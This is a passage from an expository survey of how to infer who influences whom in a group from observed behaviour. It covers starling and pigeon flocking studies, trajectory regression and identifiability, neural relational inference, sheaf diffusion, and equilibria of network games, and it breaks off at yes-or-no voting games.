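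Even displacement can miss a link if the observer examines agents one pair at a time. In an example adapted from James and colleagues, robots 1 and 2 turn left or right at random, and robot 3 turns left if their last turns were the same and right if they differed. The transfer entropy from either robot to robot 3 is zero, although together they determine what it does. Forcing robot 1 to turn left every time does not change how often robot 3 turns left, because robot 2 still turns at random. To detect the link, the observer has to take robot 2's turns into account, which gives a causation entropy of 1 bit from robot 1 to robot 3. James and colleagues object to attributing this bit to robot 1 alone, because it belongs to the two robots jointly. They recommend hypergraphs, in which a single link can join three or more agents.

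### Hidden agents and slow sampling

Causation entropy can only condition on agents in the record. If the middle agent in the chain from 1 to 3 is hidden, agent 1 appears to influence agent 3 directly. The record can look the same if a hidden agent drives both of them with different delays. Displacing agent 1 distinguishes these cases, because agent 3 responds only if there is a path from 1 to 3. To learn whether that path passes through another agent, the observer must also find the middle agent and hold it still during the test.

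Slow sampling can distort the inferred network more than a hidden agent does. Suppose agent 1 turns at random every second, agent 2 copies each turn a second later, and agent 3 copies agent 2 a second after that. If the observer records only every other second, agent 3 always repeats agent 1's previous recorded turn, while agent 2's recorded turns match neither of the other agents'. Transfer entropy is zero for both real links and one bit for the direct link from 1 to 3, which doesn't exist. Conditioning on agent 2 doesn't remove this false link, because the turns that carried the influence weren't recorded.

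### Starlings

In *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues (2007) asked whether a starling interacts with all birds within a fixed distance or with a fixed number of birds, however far away they are. They photographed ten flocking events above Rome's main railway station and reconstructed the three-dimensional positions of up to 2,600 birds.

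Ballerini and colleagues inferred the range of interaction between starlings from how the birds were arranged, not from how they responded to one another. A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely straight ahead or behind. This bias weakens through the second, third and fourth neighbours, until a neighbour's direction looks random. They took the rank of the neighbour at which this happens as the range of interaction, and it averaged between six and seven birds.

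The average distance between nearest neighbours ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. A fixed distance that contained ten birds in the densest flock would contain only one in the sparsest. The number of interacting neighbours showed no significant trend with density, which supports the idea that each bird interacts with a fixed number of others. This result also helps to identify the kind of link. If the link were physical, with starlings positioning themselves to exploit the air disturbed by others' wings, the effect should fade over a fixed number of metres. Ballerini and colleagues conclude that only vision is consistent with the result.

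That is an argument by elimination, and the figure of six or seven may not be a count of direct links. If every bird positioned itself only by its nearest neighbour, its neighbour's neighbour would also tend to lie in certain directions from it, so the arrangement would extend to birds it was not directly responding to.

Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2011), in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds*, used flight directions instead of positions. Their 21 flocking events had between 122 and 4,268 birds. Applying the maximum entropy method from the taxi study to the average alignment between a bird and its n nearest neighbours gave them

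P(all directions) = exp[ (J/2) · Σ_i Σ_(j near i) s_i · s_j ] / Z

Here s_i is bird i's direction, J is the strength of alignment, and the inner sum runs over i's n nearest neighbours. The exponent equals −V from the averaging model plus a constant, with directions in place of positions, so the graph again gives a descriptive objective.

Bialek and colleagues fitted J and n to each snapshot. The fit used only the alignment of near neighbours, but the resulting model predicted how correlation falls with distance across the whole flock and how groups of four birds are correlated. Birds on opposite sides of a flock can therefore have correlated directions without being linked. An observer who drew a link between every correlated pair would get a far denser graph than the one that produced the behaviour.

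The fitted n averaged about 21, three times the earlier estimate. To find out why, Bialek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated flock of 512 birds with a known number of neighbours, and it overestimated that number by a factor of nearly three. They attribute this to birds moving through the flock and meeting new neighbours before the influence of the old ones has faded. Correcting for this factor gives an estimate of 7.8 for real flocks, close to the earlier study's 7.0. The two estimates are not fully independent, because the studies share several authors and at least one recorded flock.

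Later work also raises a doubt about the correction. *Dynamical maximum entropy approach to flocking* (2013) extends the model to correlations between one moment and the next. *Short-range interaction vs long-range correlation in bird flocks* (2014) reports that the static and dynamic versions give very similar parameters as long as neighbours don't rearrange too fast, and that natural flocks meet this condition. If so, movement through the flock can't easily account for a threefold error in real starlings, even if it does in the simulation.

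The links in the maximum entropy model are effective couplings, meaning the strengths that a fixed, symmetric network would need to reproduce the observed alignment. If bird i counts j among its neighbours but j doesn't count i, the model splits the link equally between them, so it can't show who follows whom. It also gives every bird the same J and n, so it describes an average starling well but can't identify a leader.

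### Pigeons

In *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010) looked for leaders. They fitted GPS loggers to 13 homing pigeons and recorded 15 flights in flocks of up to ten, 11 near the loft and four from about 15 kilometres away. For each pair, they calculated the lagged correlation C_ij(τ) and drew an arrow from the bird that turned first to the one that turned later if the correlation at the best delay was at least 0.5.

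About 63% of pairs had a clear direction, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. The arrows formed a hierarchy in most flights, and only three of the 15 contained a loop, in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A. Birds near the front tended to rank higher (correlation 0.86). *Bounded entropy production constrains hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (2026) recalculated the delays from the public data and got slightly different values, which may reflect small differences in method.

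Nagy and colleagues compared their networks with random ones, which almost never have so few loops. But pigeons flying home, much like the two robots, could be responding to a common driver, and that would also produce a hierarchy. If every pigeon responded to the same landmarks with its own characteristic delay and ignored the other birds, the quickest would appear to lead all the others, the second quickest would appear to lead all but the quickest, and so on, with no loops.

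On all four homing flights, pigeons responded faster to a partner on their left, which suggests that the birds were watching each other. The difference averaged about 0.2 seconds on two flights but less than 0.02 seconds on the others. Followers also tended to fly to their partner's right, so the effects of viewing side and position are hard to separate.

Xu, Dieck Kattas and Small (2011), in *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons*, reanalysed the same data and found that leadership was more evenly shared. The most common delay was zero, and correlations were highest at zero delay. They interpreted pairs with zero delay as having mutual links. In one pair of birds that flew together 11 times, one bird led on three flights, the other led on five, and neither led on the remaining three. These changes of leader are good evidence against a fixed hierarchy. The evidence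 for mutual links is weaker, because two birds copying a third with the same delay would also have zero delay between them, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge for one pair. The loggers also recorded positions only every 0.2 seconds, so a shorter delay could appear as zero.

Pettit, Perna and colleagues (2013), in *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons*, separated the influence of landmarks from that of a partner. They released each of 23 pigeons alone 21 times, until it had a habitual route home, and then released the birds in pairs. Because they knew where each bird would have flown alone, they could see how its partner changed its flight. In 80 paired flights, a pigeon tended to turn towards its partner when they were more than three metres apart and away when they were closer. It also aligned its direction with its partner's, but hardly responded to a partner well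 behind it. These responses are much better evidence of a perceptual link than a delay between the birds' movements would be.

In simulations based on these rules, the bird that preferred to fly faster ended up in front and led the pair to its own route, but only if the simulated birds ignored partners behind them. In the real flights, the bird in front also tended to decide the route, although the effect of solo speed on route choice was not significant (p = 0.34). An arrow from A to B may therefore mean only that A was in front, and it may reverse when they change places, which could explain why A and B took turns. Being in front isn't a reliable sign of leadership either. *Decision-making in pigeon flocks* (Jorge, 2012) reports that true leaders did not take the front position right away.

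Pettit and colleagues also warn against inferring how pairs interact from the behaviour of large groups, because many different rules produce similar flocks. In a previous model fitted to whole flocks, pigeons switched from avoiding to approaching each other at a distance of about 20 metres instead of three.

Watts, Nagy and colleagues (2016), in *Misinformed leaders lose influence over pigeon flocks*, shifted the internal clocks of flock leaders. Pigeons need this clock to navigate by the sun, so the shift gives a bird a predictable error in direction. The experiment used eight flocks of five birds, according to Audubon's *In homing pigeon flocks bad bosses quickly get demoted*. Established leaders with the wrong information lost their influence over the flock in most cases. The weights in the averaging model are fixed, but pigeons can stop following a bird that goes the wrong way, so an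 observer who displaces a leader too far may remove the links the test was meant to find.

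## Reconstructing the interaction graph from trajectories

Transfer entropy and similar measures require very few assumptions about how agents move. An observer who assumes a rule of motion can instead solve for the link weights as unknowns in an equation. In the averaging model, for example, each agent moves by e times a weighted sum of its gaps to the other agents. But even an observer who knows this rule and measures every position exactly may be unable to recover the graph.

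### Different graphs with the same trajectory

Agents 1, 2 and 3 stand at 1, 0 and −1, with e = 0.1. Suppose they form a chain in which links of weight 3 join agent 1 to agent 2 and agent 2 to agent 3. Agent 1 moves by 0.1 × 3 × (0 − 1) = −0.3, agent 3 moves by 0.3, and agent 2 stays still because its neighbours pull equally hard in opposite directions. Now suppose that all three pairs have links of weight 1. Agent 1 moves by 0.1 × [(0 − 1) + (−1 − 1)], which is also −0.3, and the other two agents do the same as in the chain.

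In both cases the agents move to 0.7, 0 and −0.7. This is the original arrangement at 70% of its size, so every later step shrinks it by the same factor and the trajectories stay identical. Observing the agents for longer therefore can't distinguish the graphs, unlike in the earlier example with agents at 0, 4 and 10, where two graphs that agreed on the first step differed on the next.

Any graph with w_12 = w_23 = w and w_13 = (3 − w)/2, for w from 0 to 3, produces the same trajectory. At w = 0, agents 1 and 3 are linked only to each other, and agent 2 has no links. We therefore can't tell from the trajectory how many links there are, or even whether agent 2 belongs to the network.

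A different starting position, (1, −2, 1), distinguishes the chain from the complete graph. One step shrinks the arrangement to 10% of its size under the chain and to 70% under the complete graph. In general, one step multiplies the size by 1 − 0.3w, so the observer can calculate w after a single step.

### A rank condition on the record

Each recorded step gives one equation for agent i's weights:

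(movement of i) / e = Σ_j w_ij (x_j − x_i)

The observer can write the gaps x_j − x_i in a table, with one row per step and one column for each of the other agents. If there are n agents and the weights can take any values, the record determines agent i's weights exactly when the table has rank n − 1, meaning no column is a linear combination of the others. From the first start, agent 1's rows are (−1, −2), (−0.7, −1.4) and so on. The second column is always twice the first, so the rank is 1, but it needs to be 2. The second start adds the row (−3, 0), which raises the rank to 2.

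One trajectory is sometimes enough to recover the graph. For example, if the chain starts from (2, −2, 0), it moves to (0.8, −0.2, −0.6), and agent 1's gaps change from (−4, −2) to (−1, −1.4), so their ratio changes. But under the complete graph with equal weights, all gaps shrink by the same factor from any start. Their ratios therefore stay constant, and an observer can never recover the graph from one undisturbed trajectory.

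Random disturbances to the motion help, because each one changes the proportions of the gaps. They have to affect the agents differently, since a gust that moves every agent equally far leaves the gaps unchanged. Measurement errors only make the equations less accurate, and they do the most damage when the table barely has full rank. Suppose the true graph is the chain and the observer combines the first start with (1, 0.1, −1.1), which is almost the same. Agent 1 now moves by −0.27. If the observer measures −0.28, the equations give a link of weight 0.33 between agents 1 and 3, where there is none. If the second start is (1, −2, 1) instead, an error of the same size produces a false weight of only about 0.02.

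Recovering which links exist generically requires data as informative as recovering every link's weight does. Angulo, Moreno and colleagues (2017) prove this in *Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction from temporal data*, and prove the same for the links' signs and the number of links at each node. For example, the data on the three agents leave only one number unknown, w, but the existence of each link depends on it.

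### Learning the law of interaction too

Usually the observer doesn't know the rule of motion either. Lang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Interacting Particle Systems on Networks*, estimate it together with the graph, assuming that the agents move according to

velocity of i = Σ_j a_ij Φ(x_j − x_i) + random noise

Here a_ij is the weight of j's influence on i, and Φ is the interaction kernel, a function that turns the gap between two agents into a pull. In the averaging model Φ(x) = x. A kernel for pigeons would attract at long distances and repel at short ones. All pairs share the same kernel, which is a weighted sum of functions that the observer chooses in advance:

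Φ(x) = c_1 ψ_1(x) + c_2 ψ_2(x) + … + c_p ψ_p(x)

The unknowns are the weights a_ij and the coefficients c_k. They multiply each other, so the observer can't find them all with one linear regression. But if either set is fixed, the equation is linear in the other. The method, called alternating least squares, uses this fact:

1. Start with a random guess for the coefficients.
2. Treat the kernel as known, and find the non-negative weights that best predict each agent's movements.
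3. Rescale each agent's weights so that their squares add up to 1.
4. Treat the graph as known, and find the coefficients that best predict all the movements.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates stop changing.

The rescaling is there because doubling every weight and halving the kernel leaves the motion unchanged. This ambiguity leaves only one free number for the whole group, but the rescaling fixes one number per agent. It therefore assumes that all agents are equally responsive overall, which is false for the chain above. The true weights there are all 3, but after rescaling agent 2's two weights would be 0.71 each and agent 1's single weight would be 1. Lang and colleagues mention that an observer could instead normalise the whole table of weights at once, which would remove only the free number.

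### When the graph and the kernel are identifiable

If the observer doesn't know the kernel, a rival explanation can combine a wrong graph with a wrong kernel, and the two errors might cancel. The identifiability theorem of Lang and colleagues excludes this. Take two kernels, Φ_1 and Φ_2, whose product averages to zero over the gaps in the data, and two lists of weights, a and b. The theorem requires the combined pull

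Σ_j [a_j Φ_1(x_j − x_i) + b_j Φ_2(x_j − x_i)]

to have an average square of at least some fixed positive multiple of |a|²|Φ_1|² + |b|²|Φ_2|², where the bars denote size. In other words, pulls from two unrelated kernels must never cancel out. Lang and colleagues call this rank-2 joint coercivity, and it plays the same part as the rank condition does when the kernel is known.

The proof splits the rival kernel Φ into p times the true kernel Φ* and a remainder. The difference between the true pull and the rival's pull is then

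Σ_j (a*_j − p·a_j) Φ* + Σ_j a_j (p·Φ* − Φ)

If the rival predicts the motion perfectly, this difference is always zero, and the condition implies that both parts are zero. The true weights are then p times the rival's. Both lists of weights have size 1, so p is 1. The two graphs are therefore the same, and so are the two kernels.

This argument has a gap because the condition covers only non-negative weights, but a*_j − p·a_j can be negative. If the pull is the same at every distance, an agent's velocity is proportional to the sum of its weights. The condition holds in this case, yet weights of 0.6 and 0.8 produce the same motion as 0.8 and 0.6. The argument needs a condition that holds for weights of either sign. Lang and colleagues also prove a stronger condition that does this. It holds for a single snapshot in which the agents start at independent, normally distributed positions in up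 to three dimensions, and the kernel acts along the line between two agents.

The theorem establishes what unlimited data would determine, but it doesn't guarantee that the alternating method will find the answer, which can stop at a wrong solution that neither step can improve. Lang and colleagues therefore propose a second method, which treats every product a_ij·c_k as a separate unknown, estimates all of them by ordinary regression, and then splits them into weights and coefficients. They prove that it converges to the true values under the stronger condition. However, it has to estimate about n²p unknowns rather than n² + p. In a test with 32 agents, 16 functions and trajectories of two steps, the alternating method started to work at around 16 trajectories and the second method at around 256.

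The alternating method did well in simulations. With six agents, each influenced by two others, and 1,000 short trajectories, its error was 0.8% in the graph and 1.5% in the kernel. With 128 agents, 256 trajectories and 67 functions, the errors were about 5%. In another test, two of the 20 agents were leaders that each influenced 80% of the group. The error in the graph fell from 0.125 with 15 trajectories to 0.0018 with 100, but the method correctly told leaders from followers even with 15. All these trajectories were generated from the model that the method assumes, so the results don't show how well it would work on a real group.

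### Agents with somewhere to go

The model leaves out anything an agent would do by itself. If a bird flies home to its nest while another bird is sitting there, the flight looks the same as attraction to the other bird. A model that explains all movement by links will therefore infer a link between the two birds.

Liu, Gao and Duan (2026), in *Joint Discovery of Graph Structure and Dynamics in Stochastic Interacting Particle Systems*, add a drift term L(x_i) that depends only on the agent's own position. They estimate it by the same alternating method, either as a third step or together with the kernel. Their identifiability theorem extends the one above, and its condition is also restricted to non-negative weights. The theorem covers only pulls that depend on the position of the agent doing the pulling, whereas the pulls in their model depend on the gap between the two agents.

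In simulations of ten agents that all influenced each other, the original alternating method recovered a distorted graph when the agents had a drift, because it fitted the drift with false links. The extended method recovered the graph correctly. When the agents had no drift, the extended method estimated one close to zero, so including a drift term is fairly safe even if the agents may not need it. The error in the graph also kept falling as the number of trajectories grew, even with noisy measurements and unnecessary functions in the list, whereas the errors in the kernel and drift levelled off.

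### Neural relational inference

Regression needs a list of candidate functions and many trajectories from the same graph. In *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems*, Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues (2018) replace the list with neural networks and train them on many small groups that follow the same laws of motion but have different links. The trained networks can then infer a new group's links from one trajectory.

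One network, the encoder, infers the links. It first computes a summary of each pair of objects from their two trajectories. Then, for each object, it combines the summaries of all the pairs that include it, and uses the results to update the summary of every pair. This second pass lets the encoder account for a third object that might explain why two others move together. For each pair, the encoder outputs a probability for each type of link, and one of the types can mean "no link".

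The other network, the decoder, predicts the motion. Training draws a graph at random from the encoder's probabilities and gives it to the decoder. For each pair, the decoder computes a message from the two objects' current states, using a different network for each type of link. It adds up the messages that each object receives and uses the total to predict how the object will move. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

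average log-probability of the recorded motion, given the drawn links − KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how far the encoder's probabilities are from a prior, which is the observer's initial guess about how common each type of link is. In one experiment, Kipf and colleagues gave "no link" a prior probability of 0.91 and each of three link types 0.03. If the encoder assigns a probability of 1 to one option for a pair, the penalty is ln(1/0.91) = 0.09 for no link and ln(1/0.03) = 3.5 for a link. A link therefore offsets its larger penalty only if it makes the recorded motion at least about 30 times as probable.

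A decoder can easily learn to ignore the links. Over one short time step, most objects move in almost a straight line whatever else is nearby, so the links hardly affect the prediction. Kipf and colleagues deal with this by making the decoder predict ten steps from its own previous predictions before it receives the true state again. The small errors caused by ignoring the links then accumulate into larger ones.

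They simulated balls joined by invisible springs, charged particles, and oscillators that pull each other into rhythm. Half the pairs of balls and oscillators interacted. The charged particles all interacted, and the question was whether each pair attracted or repelled. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The percentages of pairs classified correctly were:

| System | Objects | Correlation of trajectories | Neural relational inference | Encoder trained on true links |
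|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springs | 5 | 52.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Springs | 10 | 50.4 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| Charged particles | 5 | 55.8 | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Charged particles | 10 | 51.4 | 70.8 | 94.6 |
| Oscillators | 5 | 62.8 | 96.0 | 99.7 |
| Oscillators | 10 | 59.3 | 75.7 | 97.1 |

Correlation was barely better than guessing. Neural relational inference was almost perfect for springs, but with ten charged particles it misclassified about 13 of the 45 pairs. An encoder trained on the true links was still right about 95% of the time (last column). This suggests that the trajectories contain most of the information needed to identify the links, but that training an encoder to predict motion doesn't make it extract that information.

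### Links that change

The decoder uses the same graph for the whole trajectory, which is unrealistic for a basketball team or a flock. When Kipf and colleagues applied their method to recordings of a person walking, they reran the trained encoder at every time step, and the model's predictions improved considerably.

Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, found that neural relational inference does badly on short stretches of motion, which the observer has to rely on if links change often. On the spring simulation, its accuracy was 99% when it learned by predicting 40 steps, but 81% with 20 and 69% with four. If the decoder received the true state at every step instead of its own prediction, accuracy with four steps was 54%, hardly better than guessing. A larger encoder made almost no difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the method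 learns something like correlation, which is hard to measure over a short period.

Their own method, DYARI, processes the whole trajectory at several time scales and infers a sequence of graphs together. They tested it on springs that appeared and disappeared at regular intervals. It inferred the links more accurately than the original method, whether that method used the whole trajectory or only short pieces. DYARI also had some difficulty when the springs changed every four steps. All the methods predicted the trajectories almost perfectly, despite large differences in how many links they got right.

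### Good predictions from wrong graphs

This result points to the main objection to these methods, which is that they choose the graph that predicts motion best, even though a wrong graph can predict it very well.

With five charged particles, for example, neural relational inference was wrong about nearly a fifth of the pairs, but its squared error ten steps ahead was only 6% higher than that of a decoder given the true graph. Kipf and colleagues explain that distant particles affect each other so weakly that mistakes about them hardly change the predictions. At 20 steps the gap was 24%, so predicting further ahead is a somewhat stricter test of the inferred graph, but still not a very strict one.

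Predictions can also be relatively poor when the graph is right. For the springs, the method classified 99.9% of pairs correctly, but its error ten steps ahead was about 2,500 times that of the decoder given the true graph. Both errors were tiny. An observer who knew only the prediction error couldn't tell whether it came from the graph or from the learned laws of motion.

With real data, there is often no true graph to compare the inferred one with. In basketball, the inferred links separated the ball and its handler from the other players, which is sensible. But the model predicted the players' movements no better than one that linked everybody to everybody, so its predictive accuracy is not evidence for these particular links. In the walking data, the graph of the skeleton was a poor basis for prediction, and the model inferred links between the two hands. Hands swing in opposite phases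 when people walk, so one hand's position is informative about the other's, but neither hand pushes the other. This graph describes coordination rather than physical coupling, so predicting what would happen if one arm were tied down would require a different graph.

### Forces that cancel out

In *Multi-Agent System Identification with Nonlinear Sheaf Diffusion*, Anwer, Riess and Hale (2026) prove that an observer who already knows which agents are linked may still be unable to determine what force each link exerts, even if the observer can perfectly predict the agents' behaviour from every possible starting position.

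A sheaf here is a graph in which each link has a rule for translating the states of the two agents it connects into common terms. Two robots may need such a rule because they measure position along differently rotated axes, for instance. Each link pushes its two agents in opposite directions with a force that depends on how much their translated states differ. Each agent moves according to the sum of the forces from its links, so trajectories reveal only these sums.

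Suppose three agents form a ring, and we add a constant force of 0.6 to every link. Link 1–2 pushes agent 2 forwards and agent 1 backwards, link 2–3 pushes agent 3 forwards and agent 2 backwards, and link 3–1 pushes agent 1 forwards and agent 3 backwards. The two extra pushes on each agent cancel, so all three move exactly as before. This couldn't happen in a chain, because each end agent has only one link and nothing would cancel its push.

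The theorem says that if the force laws can take any form, trajectories determine them exactly when no pattern of link forces, other than zero everywhere, cancels at every agent. The mathematical name for the space of cancelling patterns is the first cohomology of the sheaf. If agents in a connected graph compare their positions directly, the number of independent patterns in each dimension of space is

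number of links − number of agents + 1

which is the number of independent loops. It is 0 for a chain, 1 for a ring and 36 for ten agents that all have links with each other. Most realistic groups have many loops, so this ambiguity is the normal case.

Anwer and colleagues simulated the ring in two dimensions with and without the extra force of 0.6. The trajectories differed by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. They then rotated the terms in which the agents compared themselves, so that a constant force no longer cancelled around the ring. The same change in the force law now altered the trajectories by up to 0.76.

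Restricting the form of the law can remove the ambiguity. The averaging law, for example, allows no constant force. If the observer assumes a law with a few unknown parameters that all links share, it can recover them when the data satisfy a rank condition like the one for the averaging model. But the data must cover a wide enough range of disagreements, and the observer can't tell from the prediction error whether they do. In one experiment, Anwer and colleagues fitted a law with three parameters to slightly noisy trajectories. With a wide range of starting positions, the parameters were wrong by 12% and the prediction error was 0.003. When the range was narrow, the parameters were wrong by a factor of more than eight, but the prediction error was over 1,000 times smaller. The law fitted to the narrow range was accurate for the disagreements that occurred in the test trajectories and very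 wrong for others.

### What prior knowledge and interventions add

Knowing part of the graph can help an observer more than having a longer record. If the observer of the three agents at 1, 0 and −1 knows that agents 1 and 3 can't detect each other, then w_13 is zero, w must be 3, and the chain is the only remaining graph. Lang and colleagues point out that an observer can include facts like this as constraints when estimating the weights.

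Knowing the laws of motion can bring little benefit in practice, even though it leaves only the graph to find. When Kipf and colleagues replaced their learned decoder with the true simulator, accuracy in recovering the graph went from 98.4% to 98.2% for ten balls on springs. For five charged particles it fell from 82.1% to 59.6%, because the simulator was numerically unstable and gave the encoder poor feedback during training.

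Interventions are more reliable, since pushing one agent reveals all its outgoing links. If the group has gathered in one place before the push, every other agent's table also gains a row with only one nonzero gap. Pushing each agent once, and letting the group settle between pushes, therefore gives every agent's table full rank, whatever the graph is.

The same experiment can separate the graph from an unknown kernel without alternating regression. If the group is at rest in one place and the observer moves agent j a distance r away, each other agent i moves in proportion to a_ij Φ(r). Comparing how far the other agents move gives the relative weights of j's links, and repeating the experiment with different values of r gives the kernel up to a scale factor.

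But pushing the agents cannot reveal forces that cancel around a loop, because these forces cancel wherever the agents are. To detect them, the observer has to cut a link. For example, three agents in a ring may be attracted to each other in proportion to their distance and have gathered in one place. If attraction is the only force, they stay there when the link between agents 3 and 1 is cut. If each link also has the hidden force of 0.6, they spread out after the cut until neighbours are 0.6 apart.

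## Recovering the objective and the graph together

An agent that is heading somewhere by itself can look as if it is following another agent, so Liu and colleagues added a drift term to their model. An observer can confuse rewards with links in the same way. If they overestimate how much an agent wants to do something, they will underestimate how much other agents influence it, and vice versa.

### One pair of choices, two explanations

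The quadratic network game shows how this happens. Economists use it to study crime, education and cooperation between firms, according to Leng, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks*. Each agent i chooses an amount of effort a_i and receives

b_i a_i − a_i²/2 + c · Σ_j g_ij a_i a_j

Here b_i is the agent's own benefit from each unit of effort, and a_i²/2 is the cost of that effort. g_ij is the weight of the link between i and j, and c scales all the links. If c is positive, an agent's effort is worth more to it when its neighbours work hard, as with students on a joint assignment. If c is negative, it is worth less.

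At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its effort slightly, so the derivative b_i − a_i + c·Σ_j g_ij a_j is zero for every agent. Writing the efforts and benefits as lists a and b, and the link weights as a table G, gives

a = b + cGa

Suppose an observer sees two agents who both choose 2. They could each have a benefit of 1 and be joined by a link of strength 0.5, where link strength is c times g_12. Each would then choose 1 if the other did nothing, and the other's effort adds 0.5 × 2 = 1. They could also each have a benefit of 2 and no link. Any link strength s from 0 up to 1 fits if the benefit is 2 − 2s, so an error of 0.1 in the link strength produces an error of 0.2 in the benefit. Seeing the same choices again doesn't help distinguish the first two explanations, but seeing agent 1 stop work would, because agent 2 would drop to 1 under the first and stay at 2 under the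 second.

### Teams and selfish agents

The equation above assumes that the agents are selfish. A team that maximises the sum of its members' rewards behaves differently. If the links are symmetric, the term c·g_ij a_i a_j appears in both i's reward and j's, so the team counts it twice, and its best plan satisfies

a = b + 2cGa

A team therefore plays exactly like selfish agents whose links are twice as strong. The selfish agents maximise the game's potential function, which counts each link once. Even an observer who knows that both benefits are 1 can't tell whether the pair at (2, 2) are selfish agents with a link strength of 0.5 or a team with a link strength of 0.25.

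Stopping agent 1 doesn't reveal whether the agents are selfish or a team, because agent 2's effort drops to 1 in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them, because raising both agents' effort to 3 would increase each selfish agent's payoff from 2 to 3 but reduce each team member's from 1 to 0.75.

An observer could distinguish the two cases by paying agent 2 one unit for every unit of effort by agent 1. A selfish agent 1 would have no reason to respond. The team would treat the payment as an extra benefit from agent 1's effort and would move from (2, 2) to about (3.3, 2.7). This test assumes that the agents value the payment in the same units as the rest of their rewards.

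One-way links can also help an observer tell a team from selfish agents. Suppose agent 2's effort makes agent 1's effort more valuable to agent 1, but agent 2's own reward doesn't depend on agent 1. If agent 2 is selfish, it ignores agent 1, but in a team it works harder when agent 1 does, because its help is then worth more. A team that gives its members equal weight always responds symmetrically in this game, so the observer can rule out such a team if pushing one agent changes the other's effort but not the reverse.

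### Assumptions that separate benefits from links

Intervening is the most direct way to separate benefits from links, as in the example where agent 1 stops working. Without interventions, an observer needs many games played on the same graph and an assumption about how the benefits vary.

If the benefits vary independently from game to game, any correlation between the agents' efforts must come from the links. With equally variable benefits, a link strength of 0.5 produces a correlation of 0.8 between the two agents' efforts. Using regression to predict agent 1's effort from agent 2's would overestimate the link strength as 0.8, because agent 2's effort is partly a response to agent 1's. The observer therefore has to solve for influence in both directions at once.

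The symmetry of the graph also matters. If the benefits of ten agents are normally distributed, the variances and covariances of their efforts contain 55 numbers. That is more than the 45 unknown weights in a symmetric graph, but fewer than the 90 in a graph with one-way links.

Assuming that benefits are independent rules out any common cause. Suppose two unlinked agents both prefer to work when it rains, and their benefits have a correlation of 0.8 as a result. Their efforts will have the same correlation, and an observer who assumes independent benefits will infer a link of 0.5 between them.

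Another possible assumption is smoothness, meaning that linked agents tend to have similar benefits, as friends often have similar tastes. The observer then penalises graphs for which

(1/2) · Σ_i Σ_j g_ij (b_i − b_j)²

is large. This has the same form as V in the averaging model, with benefits in place of positions. It can't separate the two explanations of (2, 2), since both give the agents equal benefits. But over many games it lets the observer attribute part of a correlation to similar tastes and the rest to influence.

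Sparsity, the assumption that each agent has few links, reduces the number of weights to estimate when there are many agents. But it is not a reliable way to explain a single pair of choices by itself. Using it to explain the pair (2, 2) always leads to the explanation with no link.

### Villages, trade and referendums

Leng and colleagues turn the first two assumptions into methods. For independent benefits, they choose the graph and the benefits together to minimise

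|A − cGA − B|² + θ_1 |G|² + θ_2 |B|²

where A lists the efforts in all the games, B lists the benefits, the bars denote size, and the observer chooses c, θ_1 and θ_2. The first term measures how far the efforts are from equilibrium, and the others penalise large weights and large benefits. For smooth benefits, the expression above replaces the last term. Both methods require symmetric, non-negative weights that add up to the number of agents. This prevents the trivial answer of no links, but it also means that the methods report links between agents who ignore each other completely.

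In simulations with 20 agents and 50 games, Leng and colleagues' estimates of the benefits explained more than 90% of the variation in the true values. Their methods found links more accurately when the links were strong and the graph was sparse. In a dense graph, one neighbour's influence is hard to distinguish from another's.

They then tested the method on two real datasets. In the first, the "efforts" were 31 choices made by each of 182 households in an Indian village, such as how many rooms and beds to have, and the true graph was the friendships the households reported. In the second, the efforts were 192 choices about imports and exports made by each of 235 countries in 2008, and they compared the inferred graph with the 2002 trading network. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen linked pair gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unlinked pair, so random guessing scores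 0.5.

| Method | Village friendships | Trade network |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of actions | 0.525 | 0.523 |
| Regularised graphical lasso | 0.564 | 0.570 |
| Quadratic game, independent benefits | 0.575 | 0.622 |
| Quadratic game, smooth benefits | 0.576 | 0.677 |

The graphical lasso is a standard method that looks for correlations between two agents after allowing for all the others. The quadratic game clearly improves on it for trade, where c is negative, but barely does for the village, where none of the methods is much better than guessing. Leng and colleagues also report the values of c and the penalties that performed best, an advantage an observer without the true graph wouldn't have.

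The village results don't determine the link strength, c. The two versions of the method scored almost the same, but one used c = 0.1 and the other c = 2.6. The second value is inconsistent with the model. Each household's weights add up to 1 on average, so at c = 2.6 a general rise in effort would trigger an even larger rise, and the equilibrium would be unstable.

For the votes of the 26 Swiss cantons on 37 federal initiatives, there was no true graph to check the inferred network against. The network divided into clusters that largely matched the French-speaking cantons, the German-speaking cantons and five very conservative cantons. Leng and colleagues interpret this as evidence of strategic dependence within clusters. But people who share a language or an outlook may vote alike without influencing each other, which would produce the same clusters.

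Both methods assume the quadratic payoff. *Learning to Infer Structures of Network Games* (2022) derives a relationship between equilibrium actions and the network that holds for three kinds of game, and uses it to learn networks without knowing the payoff function. In the quadratic game, however, the observer still has to separate the links from the benefits.

### Learning from votes alone

Many records contain only yes-or-no choices. Honorio and Ortiz (2012), in *Learning the Structure and Parameters of Large-Population Graphical Games from Behavioral Data*, study these using linear influence games. Each player chooses x_i = +1 or −1 and receives

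x_i · (Σ_j w_ij x_j − b_i)

where w_ij is j's influence on i, which may be negative, and b_i is i's bias towards −1. A joint vote is an equilibrium if no player's payoff is below zero, because switching would reverse its sign. The data contain no payoffs and no information about the order in which players decided, only final votes.

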